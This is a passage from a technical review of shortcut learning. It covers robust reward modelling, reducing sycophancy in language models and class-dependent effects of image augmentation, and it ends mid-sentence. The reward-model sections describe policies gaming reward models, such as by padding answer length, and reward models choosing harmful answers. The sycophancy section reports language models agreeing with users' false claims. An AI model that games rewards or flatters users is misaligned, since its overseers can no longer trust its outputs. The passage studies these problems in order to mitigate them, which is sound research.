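|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
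| With recombined pairs | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

The gain on hard chat questions was large, but accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts matter less in mathematics and coding, which could explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. One possible cause of the decline is that off-topic answers are easy to reject, so pairs containing them don't help a model tell a correct proof from a subtly wrong one.

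### Improving or degrading one attribute

CROME, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds more specific comparisons. It requires knowledge of what makes an answer good but not of the shortcuts, much as label-flipping edits do. A language model supplies this knowledge:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
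2. It rewrites answers to improve or degrade one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer in a new pair.
3. The program places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. A standard reward model screens the new pairs, and those it gets wrong or is unsure about join the training set.

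Suppose the question is how to treat a small burn, and a good answer recommends cool running water. Gemini rewrites the answer to recommend butter, which makes it less accurate. Training on this pair teaches the reward model to penalize factual errors. But the rewrite may also have made the answer shorter, in which case the pair also teaches the model to reward length. To counter this, the same two answers are paired with a question about the capital of Peru and labeled a tie, since neither is useful there. The tie label discourages the model from scoring them differently because of length.

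Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealized model, using pairs that change a single attribute makes the estimation error grow only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a core attribute doesn't change any spurious feature. A rewrite that is clearer but also longer breaks this assumption, so the method also needs the ties.

The next table compares three models built on Gemma-2-9B, which read both answers together and predict the winner instead of scoring each answer separately. The training data comes from UltraFeedback, and reWordBench tests whether rankings stay the same after changes such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra punctuation.

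| Training data | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

CROME was no better on familiar data but clearly better on the other two tests, as expected if it removed shortcuts. On RewardBench, its lead over RRM came mostly from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). With Bradley-Terry models, which score each answer separately, the average lead shrank to 2 points, and RRM did better on hard chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%).

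Some of CROME's gain probably comes from what Gemini learned in training about good answers. When Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, wrote the edits instead, CROME's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench. A fall of half or more suggests that the generator contributes a great deal, though the researchers take the remaining lead as a sign that the method doesn't depend on a strong one.

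Removing the ties made CROME less accurate on both benchmarks, as expected from the two-feature example. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties in which the generator rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one. Ties between an answer and its paraphrase are simpler, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Placing finished answers under another question avoids that risk because it doesn't alter the text.

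RRM, by contrast, did almost as well without its tied pairs. Its other added pairs already stop length from predicting which response is preferred, whereas CROME's rewrites may not.

Both methods train on ties between answers that don't address the question. The weakness is that a network could learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic and still use it to compare relevant ones. Policies trained with RRM wrote much shorter answers, however, which suggests that this isn't all that happens.

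### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also apply this idea directly to the language model, without a reward model. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) made a user's opinion uninformative about the correct answer. It turned examples from 17 public text datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The user, an invented professor, agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true, and the language model had to judge the claim correctly either way.

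They fine-tuned four sizes of Flan-PaLM, a Google language model. Afterwards, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on political and other questions without a correct answer. Another test used false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before fine-tuning, all the models tended to agree with a user who endorsed the sum. After fine-tuning, the larger models rejected such sums almost every time, although the new data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model got worse and always accepted the false sums.

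The method worked well only when Wei and colleagues removed claims that the language model misclassified when the prompt left out the user's opinion. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct responses appear random, and it can't learn to prioritize truth over the user's opinion. The smallest model may have classified the remaining claims correctly mostly by guessing.

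Later results vary with the difficulty of the task. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used the same approach as a baseline for SmolLM, a small language model. The sycophancy score fell from 0.24 to 0.01 on 100 true/false questions in the same format as the training questions. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether models go along with false statements in mathematical problems. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B mostly on altered problems lowered its sycophancy rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%, while its problem-solving score rose from 33.4% to 37.9%.

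Wei and colleagues' filter suggests an explanation for the difference. A model can easily learn to keep its own answer to a simple question. But to reject a false theorem, it first has to detect that the theorem is false, and training on examples of correct rejections doesn't necessarily give it that ability.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces sycophancy to automated judges and personalization as well as preference data. It recommends auditing and reweighting preference data, and suggests separate checks on judges' scoring rules and on how models use stored information about a user.

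### Separating features inside the reward model

Another approach leaves the preference data unchanged and restricts what the reward model can use. CausalRM, proposed by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from the first part alone. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training changes the representation to make that predictor fail. Other loss terms limit the information in each part and require the two together to preserve the original representation.

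The method doesn't require anyone to name a shortcut or write new examples, but it isn't clear why the split should put length in the unused part. Length predicts preferences in the training data, so removing predictive information from the unused part would, by itself, move length into the score. Limiting the information in the first part works against this. But if quality and length always agree, as in the two-feature example, nobody can tell from the original pairs which one should count.

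The method nevertheless worked well in tests. In one, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in both. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy on familiar sources by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. The second predictor helped despite the theoretical concern, since CausalRM's accuracy was 3.3 points lower without it.

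The researchers describe this as a test of sycophancy, but the planted phrase doesn't express agreement with the user's opinions, so the test is better evidence about resistance to a fixed opening phrase. CausalRM's scores also varied less with length than those of two methods that specifically target length. The main baselines all change the model or its loss, so these results don't show whether CausalRM is better than RRM or CROME.

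### Does a cleaner reward model train a better policy?

A reward model can rank every test pair correctly and still have a flaw that a policy can exploit. In the two-feature example, suppose training reduces the length weight to 0.1 and leaves the quality weight at 3. The model still ranks an answer that is one unit better above one that is one unit longer. But a policy can increase its reward as much by adding 30 units of length as by adding one unit of quality, and adding length may be easier. Ordinary test pairs rarely include the extreme answers that a policy may produce constantly during training.

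Liu and colleagues trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt, they scored five answers with the reward model and trained the policy to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, before and after a statistical correction for length. ODIN is a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality.

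| Reward model | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 characters |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 characters |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 characters |
| RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 characters |

RRM's policy wrote answers 29% shorter than the standard policy's but had a slightly higher uncorrected win rate. This is good evidence that a cleaner reward model can produce a better policy. However, the policy learned from a fixed set of answers, so it had less opportunity to find new flaws in the reward model than a policy that keeps generating answers and receiving scores.

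Yang and colleagues used the latter kind of training, with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. In mathematics, they could check the policy's final answers against the correct ones. The table shows averages for familiar test sources.

| Reward model | Accuracy of reward model | Accuracy of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
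| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM, which is also designed to filter out irrelevant information, was 1.8 points less accurate than the standard reward model, but the policy trained with it was almost 20 points worse. That policy increasingly wrote incomplete solutions without a final answer in the required format. Some of the decline may reflect these missing answers more than weaker reasoning, but the reward model had failed to discourage such solutions. GoalRM had nearly the same accuracy as the standard model and trained a much better policy.

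In conversations, Qwen3-Max preferred the CausalRM policy's answer 54.8% of the time and the standard policy's 12.1% of the time, and judged the rest ties. These judgments are less reliable than checking mathematical answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models used as judges chose sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. A policy could therefore win such comparisons partly by exploiting shortcuts that the judge and the reward model share.

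Srivastava and colleagues used CROME for best-of-*N* selection, in which a language model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks one, rather than to train a policy. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 45.5% of comparisons with RRM and RRM's choice in 22.0%. On a safety test, however, every reward model picked harmful answers more often as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Standard | RRM | CROME |
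|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

The figures are success rates for harmful requests, so lower is better. CROME slowed the increase but didn't stop it, even though the language model writing the answers never changed. CROME beat RRM by 12.4 points on RewardBench's safety questions, but by only 2.3 points here.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for answers that exploit the reward model before the policy learns to produce them, and adds them to the reward model's training data. It reports greater resistance to reward hacking and better policies. It also found RRM's recombined pairs effective. Earlier research it cites found that averaging several reward models slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

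*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a matched version designed to exploit the scoring. The pairs covered 13 kinds of exploit, and the models failed severely on some of them. HARVE uses a small number of such pairs to find the directions in a model's internal representation that correspond to the exploits, then removes those directions from the final score calculation without fine-tuning the model. This outperformed the fine-tuning baselines and preserved general performance, but it still requires examples of the exploits.

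## Side effects of general-purpose augmentation

Developers widely use generic augmentation, such as random crops and color shifts, because it usually raises average accuracy. But it can lower accuracy on some classes and strengthen some shortcuts, and it helps less than targeted augmentation on images from new cameras and hospitals.

The most common of these changes is the random resized crop, which cuts out a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture, enlarges it to a standard size and keeps the original label. The smallest crops span about 28% of the picture's width and height. Keeping the label assumes that the object is still recognizable, and equally so in every class.

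In the invented dataset, a small crop of a cow in a pasture may contain only grass, but its label is still "cow". Suppose a fifth of all crops miss the animal and every crop shows some of the ground. A model that uses only shape can then classify 80% of the crops correctly and guess correctly on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. The background rule is still right 95% of the time, so cropping has made it more accurate than shape, even though every animal was clear in the original pictures. The best rule uses shape when the animal is visible and the background otherwise, so even a model that learns shape has a reason to learn the background.

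### Higher averages and harmed classes

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with minimum crop sizes from 100% of the image (no cropping) down to 8%, and averaged 20 runs per setting. Average accuracy rose as the crops got smaller, but accuracy fell from 62% to 40% on the "academic gown" class and from 68% to 46% on "barn spider".

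They also tested each of the 1,000 classes for evidence that cropping had failed to help. At 99% confidence, 26 classes showed such evidence with ResNet-50, seven with a small vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. If cropping had no effect on any class, about ten would show it by chance. The evidence of harm is therefore clear for ResNet-50 but weak for the other two.

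Balestriero and colleagues attribute much of the harm to crops that remove the labeled object more often in some classes than in others. When they tested six pretrained networks on cropped pictures, some classes were still recognizable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognize once about half of it was gone. Cropping can therefore unbalance a balanced dataset by leaving some classes with fewer pictures that show the labeled object.

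This can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay also helped some classes and harmed others, even though it penalizes large parameters and doesn't alter any images.

The effect can also carry over to a new task. The researchers froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class was 70% when the original training did not use cropping and 30% when it did. This is a single selected example, but a developer who downloads a pretrained network would be unlikely to notice such a problem.

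The researchers tried to protect the harmed classes by not cropping their pictures, but accuracy on those classes still fell as the crops of other classes got smaller. They concluded that cropping most of the classes is enough to bias the model on all of them.

### Ambiguous labels and real confusions

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of the reported harm came from ImageNet's labels. Each picture has one official label, but many pictures show several objects, and some classes are nearly synonymous. The researchers therefore also used annotations in which people had approved every label that fits a picture.

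For each class, they compared accuracy at its best crop setting with accuracy at the strongest setting, 8%. Accuracy fell by more than 4 points for 83 classes with the official labels, but for only 37 with the multi-label annotations, where no class lost more than 11 points. The average loss on the 50 most affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. For "barn spider", one of the most striking examples in the earlier study, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy under the new annotations.

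The researchers then examined which wrong answers became more common in the most affected classes. They left out animals, whose labels are less reliable.

| Confused classes | Share of confusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Nearly identical classes | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
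| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake, but other kinds of confusion can be. The gown and the mortarboard come closest to a spurious correlation, because half of the pictures that show either one show both. With stronger cropping, the network predicted "mortarboard" more often for pictures labeled "academic gown". One likely reason is that a crop of a picture labeled "mortarboard" may contain only the gown.

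### Adjusting the car, not the wheel

A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car". A network trained on such crops learns to label pictures of wheels "car", so accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Leaving the wheel pictures uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading crops come from the car class.

Turning off cropping for only the wheel class could even make things worse. Suppose training includes 500 extreme close-ups of part of a wheel, 400 cropped from pictures labeled "wheel" and 100 from pictures labeled "car", so "wheel" is the better answer for a close-up. If the program stops cropping the wheel class, only the 100 close-ups labeled "car" remain, and a close-up now predicts "car". Editing only the cows in the invented dataset caused the same kind of problem.

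Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that the network wrongly chose more often as cropping got stronger. For up to 50 such classes, they used the crop setting that minimized the total of missed pictures of the class and pictures of other classes mistaken for it. They kept the strongest setting for all other classes.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
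|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 10 confusing classes | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Adjusted for 50 confusing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Turning cropping off for the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points, while adjusting cropping for the classes they were confused with raised it by 2.4 points and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. This is strong evidence that the harm comes from interactions between classes. However, milder cropping for every class raised accuracy on the harmed classes by more than twice as much. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings and measured the results on the same validation pictures, so the gain on new pictures could be smaller.

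Adjusting the augmentation for ten classes had a similar effect on a small vision transformer, raising accuracy on its harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. But the method has to be used from the start of training. Briefly fine-tuning an already trained ResNet-50 with adjusted crops slightly lowered accuracy on the harmed classes.

Color changes can cause similar problems. RandAugment, which includes color changes, raised the transformer's average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points. Many of the classes it confused differ mainly in color or texture. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' errors class by class, since these losses may not show up in average accuracy.

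### Cues that survive a crop

The studies discussed so far measured accuracy by class, not reliance on shortcuts. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested reliance on texture directly. They suspected that cropping makes shape a less reliable cue, because a small piece of a large animal shows its fur but not its outline. They trained four networks on ImageNet with either random crops or a fixed crop from the center, then tested them on images from Geirhos and colleagues that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The table shows how often the networks chose the shape's class, out of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

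| Network | Shape, random crops | Shape, center crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, center crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops made all four networks more reliant on texture and more accurate on ordinary pictures. Raising the minimum crop size for ResNet-50 gradually reversed both effects. Burgert and colleagues' objections to this test of texture reliance matter less here, because the same test was used for every network.

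Other generic changes had the opposite effect on how much the model relied on texture. The next table shows the results of adding them one after another to ResNet-50's training, including accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.

| Training | Shape | ImageNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With color distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| With blur as well | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
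| With noise as well | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| With no crops below 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| With stronger changes and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

With these changes, the network relied mainly on shape without any training on stylized pictures. But relying more on shape did not always improve accuracy on sketches. Color distortion raised sketch accuracy by 5.7 points without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures, while avoiding small crops raised it by only 1.1 points and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.4 points.

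Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, searched for differences between training methods without deciding in advance what to look for. One comparison used ResNet-18 networks trained on Living17, a dataset derived from ImageNet, either with random flips and crops or without augmentation. Average accuracy was 89% with augmentation and 81% without. The search had four steps:

1. Train many networks on random subsets of the data and estimate how much each training picture affects each test prediction.
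2. Subtract the pattern of influence that the two training methods share.
3. Find groups of test pictures for which the remaining influences are similar, and look for a feature they have in common.
4. Add that feature to random pictures and measure how the predictions change.

One group showed spiders on webs. Adding a web to random pictures raised confidence in "spider" by 15% on average for networks trained with augmentation, but by only 1% for those trained without it. A simple explanation is that cropping a spider picture sometimes leaves only the web. Another group, of salamanders with yellow polka dots, suggested greater reliance on texture.

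The web experiment shows that standard augmentation can strengthen a particular shortcut. It doesn't show that augmentation strengthens shortcuts on average, because the search selects the features on which the networks differ most. The search also found patterns of influence that mattered more without augmentation.

Random crops can also weaken a shortcut. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes an experiment that added an artificial cue to pictures of cats and dogs, at a different position for each class. Cropping shifted the cue, but in some versions the shifted positions for cats and dogs didn't overlap, so position could still reveal the class. Cropping could raise test accuracy even in those versions, because a cue that moves is harder to learn.

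These results are compatible if cropping favors features that remain visible in a small piece of the picture. A small crop often keeps fur, grass and spider webs but loses an animal's full outline and its position in the picture. Random crops would probably weaken a shortcut like the location of stars and moons but strengthen one based on grass.

### Blending two pictures

Mixed-sample augmentation combines two training images and their labels. Mixup blends all the pixels, so an image that is 70% cow and 30% camel gets a label with the same proportions. CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another. Both assume that the evidence for each class is proportional to its share of the label.

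In *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) tested this assumption by giving blended pictures to a pretrained network. As the blending got stronger, classes that mixup harmed usually became unrecognizable sooner than classes it helped. The researchers propose DropMix, which leaves a random share of the training data unmixed. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where DropMix left about a tenth of the data unmixed. Recall is the share of a class's pictures that the network recognizes.

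| Training | Accuracy | Classes with lower recall than without mixing | Average loss in those classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 76.9% | | |
| Mixup | 77.8% | 332 | 2.2 points |
| Mixup with DropMix | 77.9% | 316 | 2.1 points |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 225 | 2.0 points |
| CutMix with DropMix | 78.7% | 187 | 2.0 points |

These counts overstate the number of harmed classes because they include even tiny drops in recall. Each class has only 50 validation images, so a change with no effect could appear to lower recall in nearly half the classes. DropMix's improvement over mixup is also small.

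The effects were larger on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. For one network, mixup raised recall by 7.3 points for beetles and lowered it by 6.7 points for dolphins. It lowered recall in 24 classes, compared with 13 for CutMix and 6 for PuzzleMix, which is designed to keep the most informative parts of both pictures. This ranking is consistent with the harm coming from lost labels, though PuzzleMix was also the most accurate method overall.

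### Other datasets and networks

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the cropping experiment on three datasets of small pictures. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's average accuracy peaked at 76.4% when crops kept about 81% of the picture, then fell to about 21% when they kept 9%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, accuracy on sandals peaked when crops kept about 41% of the picture, but accuracy on coats had already begun to fall at 81% and was near zero at about 32%.

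These drops are far larger than those on ImageNet, but lost labels may not be the only cause. Every training crop at a given setting had the same size, while the test pictures were whole. At the strongest settings, no training crop showed a complete coat. The usual random resized crop avoids this problem by including crops of many sizes.

Angelakis and Rass report that EfficientNetV2S, another convolutional network, behaved much like ResNet-50, while a Swin vision transformer was more robust or followed a different pattern. This is consistent with the first ImageNet study, which found only weak evidence of harm to transformers. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that stronger cropping harmed similar classes in a vision transformer and in ResNet-50, so it isn't clear that changing the architecture solves the problem.

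### Weighting classes as a two-player game

Another response leaves the augmentation alone and changes how much each class counts. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, treat training as a game between two players. One sets a weight for each class and tries to lower the weighted average accuracy, while the other trains the network to raise it. After each round, the first player updates the weight *w*<sub>i</sub> of a class with accuracy *v*<sub>i</sub>:

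*w*<sub>i</sub> ← *w*<sub>i</sub> *e*<sup>−*τv*<sub>i</sub></sup> / *Z*

Here *τ* sets the speed of the change, and *Z* makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose two classes start with equal weights, their accuracies are 90% and 50%, and *τ* = 1. The weaker class's weight rises to 0.60 after one round and, if the accuracies stay the same, to 0.69 after two.

Without a limit, nearly all the weight would move to the worst class. The network would then neglect the others until one of them became the worst, and the cycle would repeat. Jiang and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where accuracy fluctuated and training did not converge. Their method, CLAM, therefore gives every class a minimum weight. Across six datasets, they report more even accuracy between classes and a limited effect on average accuracy.

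They argue that uneven accuracy results from maximizing the average in general, not only from augmentation, which fits the earlier finding about weight decay. CLAM can therefore help whatever the cause, but it doesn't correct misleading crops. If "wheel" gets more weight, the network will predict "wheel" more often when a picture could be either a wheel or a car, and some of the errors will move to "car". Milder crops for cars would remove some of the misleading pictures, and developers could use both methods together.

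## When removing one shortcut increases reliance on another

Edits meant to remove one shortcut can strengthen or create another. Human editors strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction, and adding generated images can give a model a new cue, which is whether an image is synthetic. Even a perfect edit can shift a model's reliance to another cue. If two cues predict the label and developers make one useless, the model can still lower its training error by using the other.

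### A linear example with two cues

Suppose a linear model receives three features of each picture: the animal's shape, the background and the time of day. The label is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and each feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1. Shape is the core feature, and the other two are spurious. With unlimited data and independent noise, least-squares regression gives each feature a weight of 0.25. If developers randomize the background, its weight falls to zero and the weights on shape and time of day each rise to 0.33.

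The choice between cow and camel depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. Time of day still counts as much as shape, so in this sense the model's reliance on time of day has not changed.

The result is different if the noise in the two cues is correlated. With a positive correlation, the cues carry some of the same information, and the model splits its reliance on that information between them. Removing the background shifts all of that reliance to the time of day. With a negative correlation, the cues' errors partly cancel when the model uses both, so the time of day is less useful alone. In the table, a misleading cue points to the wrong label as strongly as it pointed to the right one in training.

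| Training data | Weight on time of day, relative to shape | Accuracy when only time of day misleads | Accuracy when both cues mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, noise correlation 0.5 | 0.67 | 74.4% | 41.4% |
| Original, noise correlation 0 | 1 | 71.8% | 28.2% |
| Original, noise correlation −0.5 | 2 | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| Background randomized | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Reliance on the time of day relative to shape therefore rises if the correlation is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. If shape had no noise, the model would need neither cue, and randomizing the background would change nothing. Reliance can also fall if the edit disturbs both cues, for example when the new background comes with its own lighting.

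Accuracy on pictures where only the time of day is misleading drops to 50% in all three cases, including the one where the model comes to rely less on time of day. The background in these pictures still indicates the right animal, but the new model doesn't use it. A drop in this accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model relies more on time of day.

### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset built to measure two shortcuts separately. It has 4,000 training pictures of urban cars, such as sedans, and 4,000 of country cars, such as trucks. A program pasted each car onto an urban or country background and added an urban object, such as a stop sign, or a country one, such as a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of pictures, independently of each other, so both mismatch it in only 0.25%, or 20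 of the 8,000.

The 500 test pictures contain all eight groups in equal numbers. The researchers calculate in-distribution accuracy by weighting the groups as in the training data, then measure how far accuracy drops when only the background is uncommon for the car, when only the object is, and when both are. Worst-group accuracy alone would mostly reflect the last case.

The table shows these drops, in percentage points, for methods that train without labels for the cues. All use a ResNet-50, and each figure is the average of six runs.

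| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Uncommon background | Uncommon object | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Mixup | 98.3% | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| Filling in the car or its surroundings | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice, after one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
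| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The standard network stays fairly accurate when one cue is misleading, but its accuracy falls to 28.4% when both are. CutMix tripled the accuracy drop on images with uncommon backgrounds. It splits the label between two combined images according to the area each one fills, and most of that area is usually background. CutMix also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%.

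Li and colleagues also count Chang and colleagues' filling-in method among those that amplify a shortcut. But its drop for uncommon backgrounds grew by only 0.7 points, or about one of the 125 pictures used for this measure. The method was a large improvement overall, because the drop when both cues are uncommon shrank by almost 50 points.

Just Train Twice relies on the errors of a briefly trained network, so its effect depends on what that network has learned. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The errors after one pass are therefore mostly on pictures with uncommon backgrounds, so the method corrects the background shortcut. After two passes, it corrects the object shortcut instead, and the accuracy drop on uncommon backgrounds grows.

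### Labels for only one cue

Other methods need labels for the cues in every training picture. Li and colleagues gave these methods labels for both cues, only the background, or only the object.

| Method | Labels | In-distribution accuracy | Uncommon background | Uncommon object | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
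| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

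With labels for both cues, every method reduced all three drops. But subsampling had very low accuracy, because a subset with equal groups contains only 80 pictures. Domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each combination of cues, kept accuracy at 89.0% with no drop larger than 2.2 points.

With labels for one cue, every method did worse when the unlabeled cue was uncommon. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods amplify the unlabeled shortcut. The linear example suggests that part of the change occurs because the labeled cue no longer supports the correct prediction. After subsampling by background, the network loses about as much accuracy on uncommon objects whether the background is common or not (36.4 and 35.8 points), so it has apparently stopped using the background. Its accuracy with both cues uncommon rose from about 29% to 57%.

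Subsampling by object is better evidence of a real increase in reliance on the background. That network also doesn't rely on the cue it had labels for, so only the background can still mislead it. Yet when both cues are uncommon, its accuracy is about 31%, barely above the standard network's 29%. It probably relies on the background more than the standard network does, although training on 800 pictures instead of 8,000 may also have made it worse at recognizing cars.

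Last-layer retraining increased the drop from the unlabeled shortcut much less than subsampling did, but it also corrected the labeled shortcut less. Li and colleagues describe it as the more conservative choice when some shortcuts may be unknown.

### A watermark on cartons

Li and colleagues planted the shortcuts in UrbanCars, but they also found one that was already in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a pale watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. To measure the watermark's effect, they put a transparent Chinese watermark across the center of every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W.

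The watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across a range of models, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and rose by an average of 26.7 points on cartons. When CLIP was used without further training, its accuracy fell by 4.4 points and rose by 12 points on cartons. Watermarked cartons also appear in LAION, a web dataset that researchers have used to train versions of CLIP.

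The size of the accuracy loss depends on the watermark's text. Li and colleagues tried seven watermarks and chose the one with the largest effect. A different Chinese text lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6.1 points, and the English word "shortcut" lowered it by 6.4. Some of the loss may also come from the lettering hiding part of the picture, rather than from its association with cartons. The accuracy gain on cartons is a more specific measure of reliance on the watermark, but that class has only 50 validation pictures, so each one counts for two points.

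A network trained only on stylized pictures gained 52 points on cartons, compared with 40 for the standard network. Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because repainting preserves the shapes of the letters and can make pale lettering stand out more.

The difference is only six pictures, however, and other measures point the other way:

| Measure | Standard | Stylized only |
|---|---|---|
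| Accuracy without the watermark | 76.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy lost with the watermark | 26.7 points | 17.3 points |
| Loss as a share of starting accuracy | 35% | 29% |
| Rise in average probability of "carton", all pictures | 7.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Gain on 50 cartons | 40 points | 52 points |
| Gain on 10 cartons from a newer test set | 70 points | 40 points |

The stylized network started with lower accuracy, but its loss was also proportionally smaller. These results show that stylized training left the watermark shortcut in place, but not that it strengthened the shortcut.

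### One last layer for each edit

To correct several shortcuts together, Li and colleagues propose a last-layer ensemble. All pictures pass through the same feature extractor, but each type of edit has its own last layer, and so do the original pictures. Another small classifier estimates which edit, if any, a picture has undergone. Its probabilities determine how much each last layer contributes:

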